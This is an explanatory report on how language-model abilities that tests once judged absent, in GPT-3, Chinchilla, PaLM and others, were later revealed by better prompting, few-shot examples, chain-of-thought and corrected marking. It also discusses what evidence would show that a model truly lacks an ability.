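# Language model abilities once judged absent that better prompting later revealed

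## What would show that a language model lacks an ability?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a huge number of documents. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in following instructions. Engineers don't write a model's abilities in by hand, so researchers test it to find out what it can do. They have published many negative results, which are findings that one model, or language models in general, fail at some task. In some cases a newer model later succeeded at the task. In others the same model succeeded, with its weights unchanged, after someone reworded the question, changed the settings or marked the answers differently.

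In this report, a model has an ability if it can do the task under some reasonable way of asking. A score on one test measures something narrower, so it is hard to say what evidence would establish that a model lacks an ability.

### From prompt to answer

A user or tester supplies a text, called the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters or digits long, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, according to *GPT 3*, the writer Gwern's long web page of experiments with the model. A formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a stop signal or the answer reaches a length limit.

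Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable next token, while sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose the right answer to a question is 5, and a model gives 60% to "5", 30% to "4" and 10% to "6". Greedy decoding returns 5 every time, while sampling is wrong 40% of the time. If the model instead gives 45% to "4" and 40% to "5", greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling is right 40% of the time.

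A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. The software divides each token's score z by T before converting it to a probability, so the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent in the first case become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Gwern advises a low temperature for questions that have a right answer, since a high temperature is meant to produce continuations to which the model assigns low probability.

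Temperature is one of many choices a tester makes, which are together called elicitation. Others are the wording, whether the prompt includes no solved examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot), how much text the model may produce, what it keeps from earlier turns, which tools it can call, and how the tester turns its output into a score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a model that acts through software, as the model plus its harness, the code that builds prompts, processes answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. An agent's score reflects both. Even the score on a plain question with a one-word answer reflects the elicitation as well as the model, because nobody can run a model without some elicitation.

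The method used to get a model's answer also affects the result. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a comparison by Hu and Frank on grammar. One version of the test showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better sentence. The other compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two strings. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because the first version also required an explicit judgment about grammar, which is a separate skill. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) connects this contrast with the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. On that proposal, a model's probabilities would count as its competence and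 its prompted answers as its performance.

### Why a success weighs more than a failure

In July 2020 Gwern posted a reminder for people trying out GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that a prompt and settings that worked usually turned up eventually, and that the person asking had been at fault. On the longer web page, Gwern compares careless testing to giving an IQ test to a child who is frightened, bored or not a native speaker. Such a child can easily fail, but hardly anyone gets a very high score by accident.

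A language model can do a task if at least one reasonable elicitation gets it to do so, and one good example is enough to show this. It lacks the ability only if every reasonable elicitation fails. Because the number of possible prompts is unlimited, testers always stop with most of them untried.

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) considers positive results on well-designed measures "much more reliable than negative results", because a model that fails at a task will often succeed after a slight rewording. Once somebody has found a suitable prompt, it often works consistently across different instances of the task. Bowman's main example is GPT-3. Researchers learned only several months after its public release that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning, and Bowman knew of no evaluation that could have ruled out such a surprise beforehand.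 Bowman still gives some weight to negative results, citing sound studies in which models failed despite good-faith attempts to get the best from them and naming negation as an area where the weakness looked systematic.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, early sceptics Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis granted that a longer prompt, which asked whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, led to the right choice, but they objected that "you have no way of knowing in advance which formulations" will work.

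This objection is fair as a point about usefulness, since a prompt is of little help to a user who must already know the answer to recognise a good prompt. But it does not show that GPT-3 lacked the relevant information. The longer prompt's success is also weak evidence that GPT-3 had it. That prompt offered two options, so random guessing would have picked the safe one half the time, and a single success found after the fact could easily be luck.

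A success therefore needs controls before it can support what Gwern and Bowman conclude from it. For example, a tester might ask a model how many days pass from 27 February 2028 to 3 March 2028. The answer is five, because 2028 is a leap year, but a model that outputs 5 once may have guessed or may have met the same question in its training data. The prompt must not give away the answer, and the tester should choose its wording using one set of dates, score the model on new dates, and compare the result with the score that random guessing would earn. The model's answer should change to four if the year is changed to 2027, and it should stay the same if "pass" is replaced with "elapse".

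Millière and Rathkopf conclude that successes and failures are both only "defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that later findings can overrule. That is right about single observations, but further experiments can do more to confirm an ability than to rule one out. A tester can check for luck, memorised answers and hints in the prompt with a manageable number of experiments, but however many prompts fail, another could still succeed.

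### Changes that can overturn a failure

The changes that have turned failures into successes range from changing a few words in the prompt to using a different model, and only some of them keep the weights the same.

| Change | What the tester does | Weights | Overturned with the same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Puts the question in other words or another layout | Unchanged | Yes |
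| Adding examples | Places solved cases in the prompt | Unchanged | Yes |
| Allowing written steps | Lets the model write a chain of thought, intermediate steps before the final answer | Unchanged | Yes |
| Changing the marking | Reads or judges the outputs by a different rule | Unchanged | Yes |
| Keeping memory or adding tools | Changes the harness so that the model retains earlier work or can, say, run code | Unchanged | Yes, for the model together with its harness |
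| Updating weights on the task | Trains the model briefly on examples of the task it is about to attempt | Changed | No |
| Replacing the model | Tests a newer, larger or differently trained one | Different | No |

Gwern describes what happens when examples are added to a prompt as a kind of learning, but one that takes place entirely in the temporary numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. The effect disappears when the examples are removed.

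Written steps help partly because they give the model extra computation. Millière and Rathkopf show this with Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it outputs anything. In one test sentence, someone making mini lamps from glow sticks in mason jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. The weights and the sentence stayed the same throughout. But developers have trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being told to, so when one succeeds where an older model failed, the comparison belongs in the last row of the table. Giving the same reasoning model a larger token budget belongs in the third row.

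When a model needs a tool to pass a test, people can disagree about whether the model itself has the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched people on letter-string puzzles, in which the solver works out how one short string of letters changes and applies the same change to another. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. If counting is a separate skill, giving the model that tool makes the test fairer. A critic who thinks that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle will say that the model solved it only with help.

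To show that a model already had an ability it seemed to lack, a later success must come from the same model with the same weights. Even a temporary update to the weights changes the model, and separate tests are needed to tell whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. A success by a different model does not meet the requirement at all. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes a set of commonsense questions on which BERT, a 2018 model that researchers kept studying for years, scored slightly below chance, while the later DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa's success does not overturn BERT's failure, but Bowman finds that many papers wrongly cite old failures like this one as limits of current systems.

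Outsiders cannot always tell which row of the table applies. To find questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, Marcus and Davis screened many candidates through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on the model. Gwern reports that when their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay gave the questions the game had failed to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. The game didn't let players control the full prompt, offered fewer sampling options, and may have run a version of the model with extra training on adventure stories. The improvement could therefore have come from the elicitation, the weights, or both.

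### Four explanations of one failure

Concluding that a model lacks an ability means choosing the best explanation of its failure. As *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues, the conclusion holds only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having the ability. The four candidate explanations are that the model lacks the ability, the tester asked badly, the tester marked badly, or the model is unreliable. Suppose a tester asks a model the leap-year question, requests a short reply, and runs a marking program that records the reply as wrong.

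Bad marking is the easiest explanation to check. For example, the model may have replied, "From 27 February to 3 March is 5 days", and the marking program may have taken the first number, 27, as the answer. Reading the raw output shows whether this happened.

If the output really was "4", the tester may have asked badly. The same model may count five if told to list the dates one by one, writing 28 February, 29 February, 1 March, 2 March and 3 March. The demand for a short reply had kept it from writing out the steps it needed. Comparisons with people are especially prone to this fault. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. Millière and Rathkopf recount how Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt,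 the models did as well as the people or better.

Repeating a prompt can show that a model is unreliable rather than unable to do a task. A tester might send the same prompt ten times and get the correct answer, 5, six times and 4 the other four times, with the first try being one of the wrong ones. An average score can hide the difference between inability and unreliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that attempts ten problems four times each. If it solves six problems every time and never solves the other four, it cannot do those four tasks. If it solves nine problems at least once but none on all four attempts, it is able to do nine of the tasks, but a user can't rely on it for any of them.

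The strongest current models are still inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. With four tries at each variant, or sixteen per family, their chance of at least one correct answer was 100%, but their chance of getting all sixteen right averaged 85.8%. Marking errors explain little of the shortfall, because an audit flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. Unreliability may not explain all of it either, because one success anywhere in a family is enough for the 100%, and a model that always solved three variants might still be unable to solve the fourth. The paper also included only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly earlier models had got wrong. Bowman had warned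 that absolute scores on questions chosen because they defeat a model are weak evidence about ability, so the 85.8% is a poor guide to how often these models fail on easy questions in general.

A tester can infer that a model lacks an ability once the other three explanations have been ruled out. In the leap-year case, the model would answer 4 however the tester worded the question, even with examples and written steps, and it would be one day short for every span that crossed a 29 February. Such a regular error suggests a missing rule more strongly than scattered mistakes would. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can also help. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones) and found that the probabilities of the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. This is stronger evidence than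 a run of wrong answers, which could come from unlucky sampling even if the model favoured the correct answer. But the test covered only one way of asking, and a prompt that had the model write out a running count might have produced a different result. Repeated failures don't rule out a low success rate either. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) estimates that even 128 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%.

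A tester who concludes that a model lacks an ability must still decide how widely that finding applies. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, distinguish tasks that one particular model cannot do from tasks that no language model can do. They warn against treating a poor prompt as proof of a basic incapacity, which discourages useful work, and against blaming the prompt for a real incapacity, which can leave researchers searching for months for a wording that does not exist. They ask anyone who publishes a failure to state the model, the date, the means of access, all the settings and the complete prompt, so that others can work out which explanation applies.

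## What did examples in the prompt reveal?

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, GPT-3's developers (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) published the first large record of scores that changed while the model's weights stayed the same. They tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets with no solved examples in the prompt, with one, and with a larger number, usually between 10 and 100. The examples turned a poor score into a good one on some tasks and made almost no difference on others. On one task, the score was meaningless without examples, and with them it showed that the model had failed.

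### How few-shot prompting works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can add. The tester picks 50 solved problems at random from a collection and writes them in a fixed layout, such as "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124". A new problem follows in the same layout, but the text stops after "A:". The model continues this text as it would any other. Because each of the 50 answers is a bare number, a bare number is by far the most likely continuation. The software compares that number with the correct sum, then draws new examples for the next problem.

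When a task has a fixed list of answers, software can compute the probability the model assigns to each one as a continuation of the prompt and choose the most probable, instead of having the model write an answer. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited how many examples the prompt could include.

The examples show the model the task, the form of an answer, the possible answers, and how answers depend on questions. Any of these can raise the score. The table gives Brown and colleagues' results for the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

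| Task | Chance level | No examples | One example | Several examples (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Near 0% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% (15) |
| Two-digit addition | Near 0% | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% (50) |
| Three-digit addition | Near 0% | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% (50) |
| Four-digit addition | Near 0% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% (50) |
| ANLI, third round | 33% | 34.5% | 35.1% | 40.2% (50) |
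| Word-in-Context, development set | 50% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.3% (32) |

LAMBADA asks for the final word of a passage. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a language model gives some probability to words that would carry the sentence further. The few-shot prompt presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with a one-word solution, and GPT-3's score rose by ten points to 86.4%, against a previous record of 68.0%. A single example in this format lowered the score, perhaps because the model needed several to pick up the pattern, as Brown and colleagues suggest. A prompt that brings out an ability in one model can also hide it in another. The smallest model in the GPT-3 family fell from 42.7% without examples to 22.0% with them.

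Adding one solved problem to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%. One example is too little to learn addition from, so GPT-3 must already have been able to do it. Prompting also helped with larger numbers, but GPT-3 reached only 25.5% on four-digit addition even with 50 examples, which shows a real limit. Memorised answers explain little of this, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data. GPT-3 also sometimes failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

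ANLI is a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Putting 50 examples in the prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from about chance level to 40.2%. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of such scores at about 1.2 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the smaller GPT-3 models stayed near chance with the same examples, and the best model trained on the task scored 48.3%. The examples therefore revealed a weak ability that testing with only a zero-shot prompt would have missed.

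### A score of zero on a two-choice task

In the Word-in-Context (WiC) benchmark, a model reads two sentences that share a word and must say whether the word has the same meaning in both. The correct answer is "yes" for half the pairs and "no" for the other half. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions all scored 0.0%.

Inability cannot produce that score. A model that guessed, or answered "yes" every time, would get about half the questions right, and the chance of guessing wrong on even 20 in a row is about one in a million. A model could only choose the wrong answer every time if it could identify the right one. Most likely, the software recognised none of the answers, either because the models wrote something other than "yes" or "no" or because the marking was faulty. In *OPT*, a paper on a family of models built to match GPT-3, Zhang, Roller and colleagues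 (2022) called the reported WiC numbers "questionable" for a task with two answers and left WiC out of their average scores.

One example fixed the format and raised GPT-3's score from zero to 48.6%, which is still no better than guessing. With 32 examples it reached 55.3% on the development set, the questions available for trying out prompts, but only 49.4% on the separate test set. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings, and none worked well. The zero had been uninterpretable, but the scores with examples showed that GPT-3 did poorly on the task itself with the prompts tried.

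Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 also did badly on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that this might be because GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it cannot use the second sentence while it processes the first. They proposed building a large model that reads in both directions. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that this was unnecessary. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 70-billion-weight Chinchilla stayed at chance on WiC, but Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and also reads from left to right, beat it. PaLM's success shows that a left-to-right model can do the task, but it does not show that GPT-3 can.

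Later work raised doubts about the questions themselves. Brown and colleagues print one item that pairs "An outfitter provided everything needed for the safari" with a sentence about a man who visits "a specialist outfitter to buy some boots". The official answer is that "outfitter" has different meanings in the two sentences, but a reader could easily disagree. According to *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021), people who labelled a sample of WiC agreed 80% of the time. The same paper describes a crude method that looks up the sentences in WordNet, the dictionary database that most of them came from, and guesses whenever the lookup fails. This method scores 76.1%, so a high score on the original questions could reflect stored dictionary entries rather than a grasp of meaning in context.

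*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models, with between 7 billion and about 70 billion weights, on a new set of 1,185 pairs. The models scored between 59.1% and 75.1% when they answered directly. The average rose from 67.7% to 71.9% when the prompt listed the word's possible meanings, which showed the models how finely to distinguish them. On a second set with broader distinctions, the best model reached 96.1% when given such a list and asked to explain its answer.

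Reviewers then examined 140 answers marked wrong in the new set and judged 76 of them right. This figure probably overstates the number of bad questions, because the reviewers read the model's explanation before ruling and only one person checked most of the items. The lists also gave the models extra information about the words, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, much of what looked like failure to understand words was disagreement about where one meaning ends and another begins. The models mostly erred by treating the same meaning as different. On the broader set, with no list or explanation, they recognised 94.0% of the pairs with different meanings but only 55.8% of those with the same meaning.

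### Absurd questions and "yo be real"

In the summer of 2020, the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 a series of questions. It did well on simple facts, but it also answered nonsense questions as if they were sensible. When asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, it answered one. When asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it said to use a sporgle. These replies seemed to show that GPT-3 could not tell a sensible question from an absurd one.

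Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, blamed the prompt, writing that GPT-3 was "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do" rather than trying to be right. Cammarata began the prompt with a short introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. With that introduction and two examples of nonsense questions, GPT-3 began to reject absurd questions.

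Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky, so a blogger ran a larger test and described it in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. The blogger used a longer list of examples and set the temperature to zero. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It answered the remaining nonsense question with a formula for the volume of a square. Most of its mistakes on sensible questions concerned things it could not know, such as the password to Larry Page's email account.

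GPT-3 sorted 43 of the 51 questions correctly, or 84%, but accepting every question would have scored 71%. The blogger also found signs that GPT-3 was relying on superficial clues. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" when every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, then accepted it after the blogger added two sensible ones. The blogger also rewrote the nonsense examples as similar but sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight. One was "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which shared its subject with a nonsense example about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen.

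Davis (2022), who had earlier co-written *GPT-3, Bloviator*, responded to a LessWrong post reporting success with a similar prompt. Davis thought the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than meaningful questions from nonsense. "Yo be real" is also a natural reply to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer, so Davis added a third option, "I don't know", and gave one example of each kind of reply.

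GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" to odd but meaningful questions, such as whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also replied "I don't know" to easy ones, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's license. When it attempted an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that it did better than chance at separating the three kinds of question but was "certainly not reliable". Davis also ran some of the questions with the unchanged LessWrong prompt. GPT-3 again replied "yo be real" to the ones it had rejected before, so the extra option had not caused those rejections.

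Cammarata and the blogger showed that Lacker's evidence was too weak to conclude that GPT-3 couldn't recognize absurd questions. Lacker's prompt gave GPT-3 no reason to challenge a question, and a model continuing a series of confident answers will probably produce another. When the prompt included a way to object, GPT-3 mostly objected to the right questions. Davis showed that a preference for familiar-sounding questions explains much of this success. The two tests may have used different weights, since OpenAI released further-trained versions of GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022, but the rejected rewrites in the blogger's own test are consistent with Davis's results. GPT-3 had some information about which questions were absurd, but neither prompt made it judge them reliably.

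### Two sentences that changed a grammar result

The nonsense tests were small and informal. A study of nested grammar offers a controlled comparison, with thousands of test sentences and human results for the same kind of problem. A typical item begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", and the task is to choose the next verb. The verb must agree with "boy", so "interrupts" is right and "interrupt" is wrong. The hardest items, like this one, place the singular noun that governs the verb between two plural nouns.

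In the comparison by Lakretz and colleagues, the models that did worse than people included a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. These models beat chance overall but did worse than chance on the hardest pattern. When other researchers tested GPT-3 on that pattern, it did not beat chance either. These results seemed to show a limit on how well such models can process recursion, the nesting of one grammatical structure inside another, which many linguists regard as central to human language.

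Lampinen, in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), noted that only the people had received practice. They completed 40 training trials covering every sentence type in the experiment, including the hardest, and kept getting feedback after each answer during the test.

Lampinen gave Chinchilla a much smaller equivalent of this training. The shortest prompts contained two correct sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". Both have a simpler structure than the test items and share no nouns or verbs with them. A longer version had eight sentences, none of them in the hardest pattern. Lampinen then compared the probabilities that Chinchilla gave to the singular and plural verbs. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong verb the higher probability on the hardest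 pattern, averaged over three different prompts of each length.

| Model | No prompt | Two sentences | Eight sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 91.8% wrong | 19.2% wrong | 15.8% wrong |
| Smaller model (7 billion weights) | Not reported | 24.6% wrong | 21.6% wrong |

With two example sentences in its prompt, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every pattern. When Lampinen made the task harder by adding another level of nesting, Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest pattern rose to 38.7%, which was still lower than people's error rate on the original, easier version. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people did not do clearly better than chance on their first hard sentence after training. Only 55 people had completed the experiment, and each saw the hardest pattern five times, which is too little data to tell whether they improved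 with practice.

Like a zero on WiC, an error rate of 91.8% on a two-way choice shows that the model was not guessing. Chinchilla strongly preferred the plural verb. Lampinen suggests that a model trained on internet text may reproduce the agreement errors people make in long sentences, and that a few correct sentences make a careful continuation more likely. To test this, Lampinen replaced the nested examples with correct sentences that contained several nouns and verbs but no nesting. Chinchilla still made far fewer errors than people. The prompt did not need to demonstrate nesting, so Chinchilla must have learned to handle it in training. Lampinen also searched Chinchilla's web training data and found none of the test sentences, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

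The comparison with people remains imperfect, because the people looked for grammatical errors in Italian, whereas the models chose the next word in English. With its weights unchanged, Chinchilla succeeded at a task it had failed before, and this removed the main evidence for a general limit on models of this kind. But Lampinen did not rerun the models that Lakretz and colleagues had tested, and small models often gain less from examples, so the study does not show whether a prompt would have helped GPT-2.

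### Do examples teach a task or locate it?

The two sentences given to Chinchilla seem to have directed it to an ability it already had. Examples could also teach a model a new task as it reads them. Brown and colleagues left open which of these happens in GPT-3, and thought the answer varied by task. They thought GPT-3 must have learned translation in training, but might learn to unscramble words from the prompt itself.

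GPT-3's translation scores suggest that examples in a prompt can reveal an ability the model already has. On Romanian to English, it scored 19.9 with no examples, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. The first example produced nearly all of the improvement, although a single sentence pair is far too little to teach Romanian. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued that few-shot examples often work by locating a task the model has already learned, and that a good description can do the same. In the paper's experiments with GPT-3, some prompts without examples outperformed prompts with them.

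The unscrambling results are harder to interpret. In one task, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had random symbols or spaces inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8.3% of the time without examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues took the low zero-shot score as a sign that the model learned the task from the prompt, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear in training data. But a low zero-shot score can also mean that the model did not identify the task, as the Romanian scores show. A steady rise with more examples is better evidence of learning, though the added examples might still have only made the task clearer.

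Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported a more direct test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. A prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". If the model learns from these examples how reviews relate to labels, assigning the labels at random should ruin its performance. Min and colleagues tried this with twelve models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, and scores barely fell. The examples still helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. This result strongly supported the view that examples locate a task, at least when the labels are ordinary words the model already understands.

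Some models use examples for more than recognising the task. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them, so that every favourable review was labelled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal and used the labels in their normal sense. Large models tended to follow the examples and gave reversed answers to new reviews. A model that had only recognised the task as judging reviews would not be expected to reverse its answers, so the large models must have taken the relation between texts and labels from the prompt.

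*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) measures recognising a task separately from learning it from examples. When the labels are random, a model can only recognise the task. When the labels are replaced with arbitrary symbols, which reveal nothing about the task, the model must work out from the examples what each symbol stands for. Models of all sizes got useful scores from recognition alone, but these scores hardly improved with model size or more examples. Scores with arbitrary symbols improved with both. The answer to the early dispute therefore depended on model size, since examples mainly helped smaller models recognise the task, while larger models could also learn from them.

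When a model fails a task without examples but succeeds with them, the first tester may have missed one of two things. If the examples helped the model locate a task it could already do, as with Romanian or nested grammar, the tester missed an existing ability that the zero-shot prompt did not bring out. If the examples taught the task, the zero-shot result may have correctly shown that the model could not yet do it, but the tester missed its ability to learn from the prompt. In both cases, the model succeeds without any change to its weights. A tester can often tell which happened by shuffling the example answers and running the few-shot prompt again. If the score holds up, the examples were not teaching the model how to get from question to answer.

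## Why did "Let's think step by step" raise arithmetic scores?

In late 2021, two research groups reported that even very large language models did badly at arithmetic word problems and similar reasoning tasks. Both doubted that larger models alone would fix this. By the middle of 2022, other researchers had raised existing models' scores several times over, without changing their weights, by prompting them to write out their working before answering. One of these prompts was the five-word sentence "Let's think step by step."

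### Two forecasts about larger models

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, with smaller models trained on the same data. Gopher beat the best smaller model by more than 25% on about half of the 152 tasks and failed to beat it on only 16. The gains were much smaller in mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on some tasks, including high school mathematics. Rae and colleagues concluded that "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs" for certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

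The test format did not let Gopher write anything, including intermediate steps. Apart from tasks that only measured text prediction, every task was multiple choice, and software took the option to which Gopher assigned the highest probability as its answer.

The other forecast came from OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on most of the problems and tested them on the rest. From what they called a naive extrapolation of the results to larger models, they estimated that solving 80% of the test problems would take a model with 10^16 weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

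These models did write out their solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues knew that this mattered. A 6-billion-parameter model trained to write full solutions solved 20.6% of the problems, while one trained to give only the final answer solved 5.2%. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not show how prompting affects a single model. By contrast, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reported that accuracy on a harder set of problems fell when models wrote their own solutions before answering, and that many of the steps they wrote were illogical.

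### One problem and two prompts

The first large gains without changing the model's weights came from new solved examples in the prompt. An ordinary few-shot example gives a question and a bare answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to the answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The answer states that two cans of three make six balls, then adds five and six before giving 11. Eight such examples raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%.

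A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported large gains without any examples in the prompt. In one problem, Megan receives 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her older sister, and the model has to work out how long the candy will last if she eats 8 pieces a day. When the prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model answered three days instead of two.

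Their method runs the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step", which the model continues. In this case, it wrote that Megan had 16 pieces in total, which would last two days at eight a day. Software then joins the question, the phrase and the model's working into a second prompt and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continued with 2. Free-form working can end anywhere, so the second run puts the answer where a marking program can find it.

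Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They used greedy decoding, so the zero-shot results don't depend on random sampling. MultiArith contains 600 word problems that, like Megan's, take more than one step. Every row of the table is for the same model with the same weights.

| Prompt given to text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | GSM8K |
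|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with written steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the phrase | 92.8% | 51.5% |

The model scored far lower with eight examples that omitted the steps than with the phrase and no examples. Brown and colleagues' few-shot prompts had often helped GPT-3 by showing it what an answer looks like. On these problems, such examples raised scores much less than written steps did, because they still led the model to answer without any working.

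Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise, since a model that had memorised an answer could have given it without any steps. The data for text-davinci-002's further training also ended in June 2021, four months before Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues read 50 MultiArith solutions that had reached the right answer and judged the reasoning correct in 94% of them.

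These results weakened both forecasts in different ways. PaLM, which had no special training on the problems, was given eight examples with steps. It solved 74.4% of GSM8K when software sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. That is close to 80%, the score Cobbe and colleagues had estimated would require a model with more than 18,000 times as many weights. They had assumed that the method would stay the same, with one solution per problem from a model trained on the dataset.

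Neither Wei and colleagues nor Kojima and colleagues tested Gopher, so its failures still stand. In general, though, models' scores on multi-step problems rose slowly or not at all with size when they answered directly, while the largest models' scores rose steeply when they wrote out steps. Rae and colleagues were right that scale alone was not enough, because the gains required both a large model and room to write. But their tests could not have revealed that the models lacked room to write. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

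### Where the phrase did not help

The phrase made little difference on problems that take one step. Text-davinci-002's score rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on SingleEq and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, both sets of simpler word problems. Wei and colleagues likewise found tiny gains or losses on single-operation problems.

Writing out steps can even lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one AddSub problem, Melanie, who already owns four games, buys three video games for $6.95, $7.90 and $7.73. The model correctly added the prices to get $22.58, but then subtracted 4 for the games she already owned and answered $18.58. Among 50 wrong solutions to MultiArith problems, Kojima and colleagues attributed 10% to a single unnecessary step like this one.

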